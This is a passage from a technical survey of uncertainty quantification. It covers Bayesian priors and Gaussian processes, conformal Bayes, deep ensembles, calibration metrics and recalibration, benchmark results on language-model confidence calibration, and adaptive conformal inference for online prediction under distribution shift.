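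Fong and Holmes also tested a bad prior, on records of 442 diabetes patients. With a reasonable prior, 80% intervals for disease progression had 81% coverage. With a prior that strongly favoured very low noise, coverage fell to 56%, even with about 300 training patients. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, and coverage fell from 78.5% to 49.2%. The drop was probably larger because they trained on fewer patients, which gave the prior more weight. The bad prior was extreme, though. Judging by the width of the intervals from the reasonable prior, the noise was about 35 times the scale set by the bad one.

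### Gaussian processes and neural networks

The thermometer model has one unknown number. For a prediction that varies with the input in an unknown way, one can put a prior on the whole function f. A Gaussian process does this by treating the values of f at any list of inputs as jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) says how strongly the values at two inputs go together, and a common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

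Here s is the typical size of the function and ℓ is the distance over which it changes appreciably. After one training case at x₁, with noise variance σ² and prior mean zero,

Var f(x) = s² − k(x, x₁)²/(s² + σ²).

The subtracted term comes from the training case and shrinks toward zero as x moves away from x₁. With s = ℓ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the 90% interval for f is ±0.16 at the training input, ±1.31 one unit away and ±1.64 three units away, which is as wide as it was before any data. With many training cases, a matrix version of the formula behaves the same way.

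The formula does not use the training answers. The interval widens because the new input is far from the training inputs relative to ℓ, not because of observed errors there. If the real function changes faster than ℓ allows, the prediction intervals are too narrow between training points. Developers usually estimate s and ℓ from the data, but this helps only in regions the data cover.

A neural network can have millions of parameters, called weights, and nobody can compute its posterior exactly. Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. The method in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) gives each weight a distribution instead of a single value, usually an independent normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Training chooses these numbers to minimise

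E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where w stands for the weights, q is their approximate distribution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. The sum differs from KL(q ‖ posterior) only by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from q and averages the results.

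Treating weights as independent can understate their uncertainty. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation only 44% as large as the true one.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no special training. Dropout is a common technique in which the program switches off random units of the network at each training step, to prevent overfitting. Programs normally stop doing this when they make predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the same input through the network T times and get T slightly different outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T. The prediction is their average ȳ, and its variance is approximately

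1/τ + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)².

The sum reflects uncertainty about the weights. The noise variance, 1/τ, follows from the training settings and the assumed prior. Gal and Ghahramani prove that ordinary dropout training approximately fits a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes.

Gal and Ghahramani tried this on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, an ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. A Gaussian process and the dropout networks also gave absurd values, but with wide uncertainty. The width depended on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible. The spread also doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. With a single weight m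 that the program keeps with probability p, the outputs for input x have standard deviation |mx|√(p(1 − p)), however many cases were used to estimate m.

Simulation can reveal a poor approximation of the posterior. One draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them, runs the approximate method on the data and counts how often its intervals contain the parameters. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, use the results to widen intervals that are too narrow. They tested this on the thermometer model by making the posterior three times too narrow, which cut the coverage of a 90% interval to about 42%. Their two methods widened the intervals by factors of 2.98 and 3.08, which raised coverage to 89.6% and 90.9%. Because the simulated data come from the assumed model, this procedure can correct errors in the computation but not in the model itself.

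### Conformal Bayes

Someone who only partly trusts a Bayesian model can use it to score answers and rely on the conformal rank argument for coverage. Conformal Bayes is full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as the score. It updates the posterior with each candidate answer in turn and keeps the candidate unless its density ranks among the lowest. The update treats the n observed cases and the candidate alike, so marginal coverage holds for any prior and likelihood, as Deliu and Liseo (2025) stress in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*.

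Vovk, Wasserman and others proposed this for conjugate models, where updating is easy. Fong and Holmes later extended it to any model that lets one draw samples θ₁, …, θ_T from the posterior. Adding the case (x, y) changes the posterior only by the factor f_θ(y | x), so they reuse the old samples and give θₜ a weight proportional to f_θₜ(y | x). For 133 test patients and 100 candidate answers, this avoids 13,300 refits. The reweighting makes the coverage guarantee approximate, and the weights can be unreliable if one new case would change the posterior a lot.

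In the diabetes test with the bad prior, conformal Bayes had 81% coverage, against 56% for the credible intervals. In the five-group simulation, Fong and Holmes ranked each case only against others in its group, and coverage was between 79% and 84% in every group. The intervals averaged 7.3 units in the noisiest group, twice the Bayesian length, and 1.2 units in the quietest, where the Bayesian intervals averaged 3.6. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) adapts the same combination of conformal and Bayesian methods to measuring how close a quantum state is to the intended one.

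In a third test, on whether breast tumours were malignant, a doctor would prefer the credible sets to the conformal Bayes sets. With an 80% target, the credible sets had 99% coverage and conformal Bayes had 81%. But conformal Bayes sets contained 0.81 answers on average, which means that nearly a fifth of patients got an empty set. The credible sets were never empty and contained 1.06 answers on average. Wu and colleagues got similar figures and took the excess coverage as confirmation that credible sets are unreliable, but with so accurate a model, sets that are never empty could hardly have had lower coverage.

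Conformal calibration can also reduce coverage on unfamiliar inputs. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction …*, consider models whose credible sets cover more calibration cases than required. Calibration shrinks those sets to meet the target, which makes them more likely to miss the correct answer on unfamiliar inputs, where the conformal guarantee no longer applies. For an overconfident model, calibration enlarges the sets and tends to help.

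### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Snell and Griffiths connect the two approaches differently, by keeping the conformal calibration set and treating the expected loss on future cases as the unknown quantity. Their method is named after Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an integral, in this case the expected loss, by putting a prior on the function being integrated.

Fix a setting λ and sort the n calibration losses, ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎. They divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 gaps. Let Uᵢ be the share of future cases whose loss falls in gap i. If the cases are independent draws and the losses have a continuous distribution, then across calibration sets

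(U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁) ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1),

which means that every way of dividing 1 into n + 1 shares is equally likely. The losses inside a gap are unknown, but none exceeds the gap's upper end, and none in the last gap exceeds the maximum loss B. The expected loss L is therefore at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B.

Snell and Griffiths prove that, for any prior, the posterior probability that L ≤ b is at least the probability that L⁺ ≤ b. A user can then choose the smallest λ for which L⁺ ≤ α holds with probability 95%.

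Each share averages 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B)/(n + 1). Requiring this mean to be at most α gives exactly the conformal risk control rule. If the loss is 1 for a miss and the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the mean is 1 − k/(n + 1), and the same requirement gives split conformal prediction. In this reading, both methods use the mean of L⁺ but not its spread.

When the loss is simply hit or miss, 1 − L⁺ has the same Beta distribution as coverage, so the Bayesian version changes the interpretation but not the rule. It can make more difference when the loss is graded, such as the share of objects in a photograph that a program fails to name.

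Snell and Griffiths tested this loss on the MS-COCO photograph collection, with 1,000 calibration images and 10,000 random splits. They wanted the loss to exceed the target in no more than 5% of splits.

| Method | Splits above the target loss | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| High-probability bound using Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| L⁺ ≤ α with probability 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

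Conformal risk control guarantees a limit only on the average loss, so the first figure does not show that it failed. The comparison with Hoeffding's inequality is more informative, because both methods are designed to keep the loss within the target for most calibration sets, and the new method does so with prediction sets about 15% smaller. A sharper inequality would narrow that gap. In a simulation with only ten calibration cases, the loss exceeded the target in 0.11% of trials with the new method and 20.92% with conformal risk control, compared with the 5% that the new method permits. The new method's average loss was 0.18 against a limit of 0.40, so it was much more cautious than necessary with so little data.

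The claim about every prior needs a qualification, because the theorem assumes that the Dirichlet law, which describes the shares before anyone sees the losses, still holds afterwards. Suppose someone is almost certain that losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that L is 0.5. Two calibration losses of 0.1 and 0.2 would hardly change that belief, yet L⁺ is below 0.5 with probability 65%. The result covers ignorance about how losses behave within the gaps, but not strong prior beliefs about how many cases each gap contains.

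### Prediction sets and predictive distributions

Datta and colleagues argue that a conformal set rule and a Bayesian predictive distribution are different kinds of object. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every set of answers, so one can update it on new information and use it to weigh the consequences of different actions. A conformal rule gives a set and a coverage guarantee. A doctor given a set containing eczema and melanoma cannot tell from it whether melanoma has a probability of 2% or 40%, a difference that could decide whether to take a biopsy.

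They also show that a conformal set for the same input can change when the population does. In their example, the answer is noise around zero with standard deviation 1 + x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Values of x are spread evenly in one population, while low values are more common in the other. With a 90% target, absolute residuals as scores and many calibration cases, the interval for every x is about ±2.5 in the first population and ±2.1 in the second, although the noise at any given x is the same in both. Each interval has the right coverage for its own population, but neither describes the uncertainty at a given x. Dividing the absolute residuals by the correct noise level would remove this dependence on the population. A Bayesian model avoids it only if it models the noise correctly.

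Another argument is about turning conformal ranks into probabilities. Before anyone sees the data, a new value is equally likely to fall in each of the n + 1 intervals formed by n old ones. The statistician Bruce Hill proposed assigning the same equal probabilities after seeing the data. Datta and colleagues, building on work by David Lane and William Sudderth, prove that no ordinary joint probability distribution for exchangeable data can make Hill's proposal true at every n.

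We can see why with one old value, Y₁, and one new value, Y₂. Suppose that, whatever the value of Y₁, Y₂ is larger with probability ½. Then for any number M, the outcomes with Y₂ > Y₁ > M have half the probability that Y₁ > M. By exchangeability, the outcomes with Y₁ > Y₂ > M have the same probability. Together, these outcomes account for all the probability that Y₁ > M, so Y₂ exceeds M whenever Y₁ does. This holds for every M, and also with the two values swapped, so Y₁ and Y₂ must always be equal. This contradicts the assumption that Y₂ is larger with probability ½.

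This applies to Snell and Griffiths, whose Dirichlet law gives the next loss a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling in each gap once the losses are known. Their distribution therefore cannot be the posterior from an ordinary prior at every n. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, derive similar weights from an explicit prior, but only in the limit where the prior's own weight goes to zero. They also note that Bayesian credibility and frequentist confidence coincide in the original construction because the Dirichlet law is an exact fact about repeated sampling. The method's practical value depends more on that fact than on its Bayesian interpretation.

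None of this affects marginal coverage, as Datta and colleagues accept. They recommend a probability model for decisions that involve updating or costs, with a conformal step as a final check. They prove that treating conformal sets as beliefs can lead to contradictions, but acknowledge that they have not measured how often this happens in practice or how much harm it does.

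## Ensembles and recalibration: reliability shown by measurement

A doctor who wants a probability of melanoma can get one without choosing a prior. The practical approach is to take the best probabilities a model gives, correct them on held-out cases, and trust them only as far as further tests support them. Meteorologists judged rain forecasts this way long before anyone did so with neural networks. The approach needs little theory, but every test result is an estimate from a limited number of cases and may be wrong.

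### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks and the following procedure for numerical answers:

1. Give each network two outputs for an input x, a predicted mean μ(x) and a predicted variance σ²(x).
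2. Start each network from different random weights and show it the training cases in a different random order.
3. Train each network on all the training data to minimise the average of ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x)).
4. Combine the M networks' predictions.

In the training formula, a larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term, so the best σ²(x) is the average squared error at x. Training each network on a different random sample of the cases made results worse, probably because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

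The combined prediction is approximately normal, with a mean μ* equal to the average of the networks' means and variance

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)².

The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is how much their means disagree. Suppose five networks predict hospital stays, each with a standard deviation of one day. For a familiar patient, they all predict a mean of 5 days, so the 90% interval is 3.4 to 6.6 days. For an unusual patient, their means are 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8 days. The variance is then 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the interval widens to between 1.1 and 8.9 days. When the answers come from a fixed list, the ensemble averages the networks' probabilities.

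A common shortcut is to train networks that predict only a single value and to use the spread of their predictions as the whole variance, which leaves out noise in the data. In a test with 20 training cases, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates than learning the variance.

In their experiments, ensembles matched or outperformed Monte Carlo dropout. But the networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because they share their training data and usually their design, and so can all make the same mistake. Finding out whether the intervals are wide enough therefore requires measurement.

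### Three ways to score probabilities

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of an event in case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Because few cases share exactly the same probability, developers usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|,

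where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, p̄_b their average stated probability and ȳ_b the share in which the event happened. The other two scores need no bins:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Lower is better for all three. A constant forecast equal to the base rate has an ECE of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

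In a hypothetical clinic, half the lesions have a 10% chance of being malignant and half have a 50% chance. One program assigns 30% to every lesion, and another assigns each lesion its correct probability. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second has a lower Brier score (0.17 versus 0.21) and a lower log loss (0.51 versus 0.61).

The Brier score and log loss are proper scores, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected result. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the true probability is q and the program states p, the expected score is

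q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest at p = q. A program that knows that a lesion has a 10% chance of being malignant can only lose by saying 30%.

The two proper scores, the Brier score and log loss, differ most on confident errors. The penalty for giving a 99.9% probability to something that does not happen is almost 1 under the Brier score, whose maximum is 1, and 6.9 under log loss, which has no maximum.

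But a proper score measures more than calibration. If r is the actual frequency among cases that receive the number p, the expected Brier score is E[(p − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)]. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when r is close to 0 or 1, which depends on how well the program separates likely events from unlikely ones and on how easy the questions are. A good Brier score can therefore come from easy questions, and a bad score alone does not show which term is large.

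### Temperature scaling and histogram binning

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the large networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. A network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still reduce its log loss on them by raising its confidence. During one phase of training on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on test images got worse.

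Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number. A network first computes a raw score zⱼ for each answer j and then turns the scores into probabilities:

1. Train the network and leave its weights fixed.
2. Divide every raw score by a temperature T, so that the probability of answer j becomes exp(zⱼ/T)/Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases.
4. Use that T for all new cases.

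If the raw scores for eczema, psoriasis and contact dermatitis are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities at T = 1 are 84%, 11% and 4%. At T = 2 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. Changing T doesn't change the order of the answers, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

Histogram binning instead replaces the model's numbers with observed frequencies. For a question with two possible answers:

1. Compute the model's score for each held-out case and sort the cases by score.
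2. Cut the list into B bins with equally many cases.
3. In each bin, compute the share of cases in which the event happened.
4. Give each new case the share for the bin that its score falls into.

If a clinic divides 1,000 cases by score into ten equal bins, and 81 of the 100 lesions in the highest bin were malignant, every future lesion with a score in that range gets a probability of 81%.

Guo and colleagues cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 2.7% with histogram binning. Some of the remaining 1.3% may be measurement noise. On a set of news articles where ECE was already 0.85%, neither method helped. A more flexible method, which fits about 10,000 parameters where temperature scaling fits one, raised the CIFAR-100 ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

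For numerical answers, the corresponding aim is for prediction intervals to have the stated coverage at every level, so that 50% intervals contain half the answers and 90% intervals contain nine tenths. In a large experiment, Dheur (2025), *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, compared ways of achieving this. Correcting the predictions after training gave the best calibration, and Dheur proved a link with conformal prediction that gives such corrections finite-sample coverage guarantees. But the corrections typically made log loss worse, so Dheur developed a procedure that includes the correction in training.

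### Noise in the calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose it gives probabilities near 0.5 and each bin holds 100 cases. The observed frequency in a bin then varies around the true one with a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. ECE averages the absolute deviations, and the mean absolute deviation of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.04, although the true calibration error is zero.

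With 10,000 cases in each bin, the figure would be 0.004. Using more bins for the same data increases the bias, but using fewer can hide real errors because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

One remedy, from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction on one part of the data and measures how much it improves the predictions on another part. A poor correction can only lower that estimate, so the method is more likely to miss miscalibration than to report it where there is none. A reported ECE means little without the number of test cases and bins.

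### What held-out cases can guarantee

Gupta and colleagues proved that, for questions with two possible answers, recalibration can carry a guarantee that holds for every data distribution only if the method groups predictions into bins. Temperature scaling and similar methods give a different output for every score, so they cannot guarantee an error below 0.2 with 90% probability for every distribution, however many calibration cases there are.

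We can see why by comparing two situations in which no score occurs twice. In the first, every case is a fair coin flip. In the second, each score has a fixed answer, zero or one, with no visible pattern across scores. The calibration data look the same in both. A method that gives each score its own output, somewhere near 50%, is about right in the first situation and off by about 50 percentage points in the second. If the method instead gives many scores the same output, that output only has to match the average frequency of ones among them, which we can estimate from the data.

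Temperature scaling still produces large measured improvements, and real frequencies usually change gradually with the score. But its reliability depends on assuming this gradual change and on test results, and a binned ECE could not detect the second situation.

For histogram binning, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee. If a bin holds m independent cases, the observed share differs from the true frequency by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With the Bonferroni correction for B bins, the margin that holds for all of them at once with probability 1 − α is

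ε = √(ln(2B/α)/(2m)).

*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves that this holds even when the same cases also determine the edges of the bins, as long as the cases at the edges are left out. With 1,000 cases in ten equal bins, m is at least 99, so at 90% confidence every bin's probability is within about 16 percentage points of the true frequency. For a stated probability of 81%, the true frequency could be anywhere from 65% to 97%.

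Five bins would reduce the margin to ±0.11 but would give more patients the same number. A margin of ±0.05 with ten bins requires about 10,600 cases. Conformal prediction can guarantee 90% marginal coverage with only 99 cases, because it estimates one threshold rather than a frequency for every bin.

Hoeffding's inequality gives especially loose limits for rare events. In a bin of 99 cases with no malignant lesion, it gives an upper limit of 16%, while an exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives about 5%. Gupta and Ramdas also tested ten bins on records of credit card defaults. About 500 calibration cases were enough to keep the error within 0.1 for 90% of clients, averaged over calibration sets, while their theory requires 1,500. An earlier analysis, which used separate cases to set the bin edges, required about 17,500.

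### How well calibrated language models are

One way to get a probability from a language model is to sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and take each group's share as its probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that these probabilities are well calibrated on question answering for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions systematically breaks this calibration, as does letting the model reason in writing before it answers.

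The other kind is stated confidence, a number that the model writes next to its answer. It is available even when a company hides the output probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, wording from well-known books and facts that the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. For comparison, a volunteer answered with internet access and one minute per question.

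| | Right answers | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The differences among the top models mean little, because with 200 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of 0.10 could have an expected ECE of roughly 0.06.

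The same models can be much less well calibrated on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions and reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46 percentage points, and GPT-5 Pro answered 32% correctly with an error of 49. These errors are partly due to question selection, since the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but above 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

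Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test of AI agents answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Models are also overconfident when they predict their own success before starting a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) finds that on one set of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points (Brier score 0.21), and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 points. On a harder set, the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points.

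Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a much larger gap in research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it assigned itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated probability for the 87 that remained after an audit was 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would have scored. Because the model picked the problems, the list probably favours those whose difficulty it underestimated, so the gap might be smaller on problems someone else chose.

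Its stated probabilities still helped distinguish the problems it settled from those it didn't. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, but this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. Recalibration on similar problems could lower such probabilities without changing their order.

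Recalibration could do much less for the phone-sized model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026). Its stated confidence was about 99% throughout, with an ECE of 70 percentage points, and ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Recalibration would replace nearly every 99% with about 29%, which would be calibrated but would give users no reason to trust one answer more than another.

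## Online adjustment: long-run coverage without a distribution

Recalibration on held-out cases works as long as future cases resemble them. A company that forecasts electricity demand can't count on this, because heatwaves, new factories and price changes keep altering the pattern. But it soon learns what demand actually was. Online adjustment uses this feedback, instead of an assumption about the data, to set the size of the next prediction set.

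### Adaptive conformal inference

The basic method is adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. As in split conformal prediction, the program returns every answer whose nonconformity score is below a threshold taken from earlier scores. At step t the threshold is the 1 − α(t) quantile of those scores, so a lower level α(t) gives a larger set. Once the right answer arrives, let err(t) be 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The next level is

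α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the level can hold steady only if about a tenth of the sets miss.

The proof has two steps. First, the level cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls. Each update changes the level by at most γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

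Second, adding up the updates from step 1 to step T cancels all the levels in between:

α(T + 1) − α(1) = γ Σ (α − err(t)).

Dividing by γT turns the right-hand side into the gap between α and the average error rate. Since α(T + 1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

This holds for every sequence of data. If α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000.

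A gap as large as 0.091 can arise only from too few misses. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, so misses can exceed the target by at most 0.11/0.01 = 11. After 1,000 steps, the number of misses is therefore between 9 and 111.

A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up the response to change, but it also makes the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès show that γ should be larger when the shifts are larger, but nobody knows their size in advance. They used 0.005 in their experiments. In one, they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a standard financial model refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days. With a fixed level of 0.1, the intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over 500-day windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance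 of a miss. They plotted four stocks on which the fixed level had clearly failed, but ACI also did well on the other eight.

### What the bound permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it concerns only the average over the stream. As with marginal coverage, a program could meet it without looking at the data, here by repeatedly returning nine infinitely wide intervals and then an empty one. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an even less useful rule, which returns the widest possible interval for the first 90% of the steps and a zero-width interval, which would be wrong, for the rest.

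ACI does react to the data, but its misses can also cluster. Suppose that 400 calm days without a miss raise the level from 0.1 to 0.5. If a crisis then makes every forecast much less accurate, ACI can miss 56 times in a row before the level drops below 0 and the interval becomes infinite. The error rate over the whole period is 12%, well within the bound.

Prediction intervals can meet their coverage target on average and still miss often for weeks at a time. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) report that the 80% intervals of the ensemble used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention covered 82% of weekly COVID-19 death counts in California between late 2020 and late 2022. During the first winter wave, the intervals missed eight times in ten weeks.

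With a large step size, ACI can achieve good coverage by returning infinite intervals, which are unhelpful. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next interval is infinite. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used this setting to forecast Amazon's share price, coverage stayed very close to 90%, but only because ACI often returned infinite intervals.

Stable data do not remove the problem. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a related rule that adjusts the score threshold q(t) itself:

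q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α).

They prove that with a fixed step size η, a fixed model and independent draws from one distribution, the chance of covering the next case is 0 at infinitely many steps and 1 at infinitely many others. This happens because any finite run of unlucky draws eventually occurs, and a long enough run pushes the threshold to an extreme. With a small step size, this could take an extremely long time, so the result matters mainly for large step sizes.

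### Smaller steps, forecasts of error and shorter windows

A natural remedy is to shrink the step size over time. If the scores lie between 0 and B and the step size η(t) never increases, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the coverage gap after T steps by

(B + η(1))/(η(T)·T).

For independent draws, with a decaying step size such as t^(−0.6), the threshold also settles at the correct value under mild conditions, so coverage approaches 90% at each step and not just on average. But the worst-case guarantee is looser. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound after 10,000 steps is 0.05, compared with 0.002 for a fixed step size of 0.05. The threshold also adapts more slowly to a late shift. After 10,000 steps, raising it by 0.1 takes 28 misses in a row with the decaying step size and three with the fixed one.

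On about 3,000 series from the M4 forecasting collection, the fixed and decaying step sizes both had average coverage of about 90%, but 1.1% of intervals were infinite with the fixed step size and 0.7% with the decaying one. A version that enlarges the step size again after 10 misses or 30 hits in a row reduced the share of infinite intervals to 0.5%, but its coverage was 88.5%.

Conformal PID control, named after a standard type of industrial controller, tries to anticipate errors as well as react to them. A second model, the scorecaster, predicts the next threshold from past data, and the program adds a correction that depends on all the misses so far:

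q(t + 1) = q̂(t + 1) + r(Σ (err(i) − α)).

Here q̂ is the scorecaster's prediction, and r is a function that rises steeply once misses exceed the target by too much. If the excess reaches a set limit, r makes the interval wide enough to ensure that it contains the true value. That limit may grow with T, but only more slowly than T, so the average error rate approaches α however poor the scorecaster is.

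Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network retrained daily made the forecasts, and the target coverage was 90%.

| | ACI | Conformal PID control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Average width | Infinite | 0.174 |
| Median width | 0.426 | 0.175 |
| Width at the 95th percentile | Infinite | 0.249 |

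The intervals were narrower mainly because the scorecaster learned a daily pattern in the neural network's errors. The researchers expect such large gains only when the original forecasts have predictable errors, and they found that a scorecaster can make the intervals less stable when the errors have no pattern left.

In the California forecasts, the scorecaster learned from errors in other states and reduced the winter misses from eight to three. Its intervals were also 37% wider on average over the two years, and their overall coverage was 86% against a target of 80%, so some of the improvement came from intervals that were wider than the target required.

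Other methods choose the step size automatically. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and favour those that did best recently. They measure performance by pinball loss, which at a 90% target penalises a level that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. They prove that the method has low regret over every window of a given length, where regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* aims for similarly low regret over windows of all lengths.

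A method can have low regret and still fail to cover. Suppose every score equals S and the program sets its threshold at S − 1/√t at step t. The threshold approaches the best value, so average regret shrinks to zero, but every set misses. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, discuss the opposite case, in which every set covers. They prove that low linearised regret, a stricter condition, does imply long-run coverage, and they use this result to build a method with no step size to tune.

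### Late labels

All these guarantees assume that the program learns about each hit or miss before making its next prediction. A forecast of demand ten hours ahead breaks this assumption if the program makes one every hour.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the simplest adaptation. If results arrive τ steps late, the update becomes

α(t + τ) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

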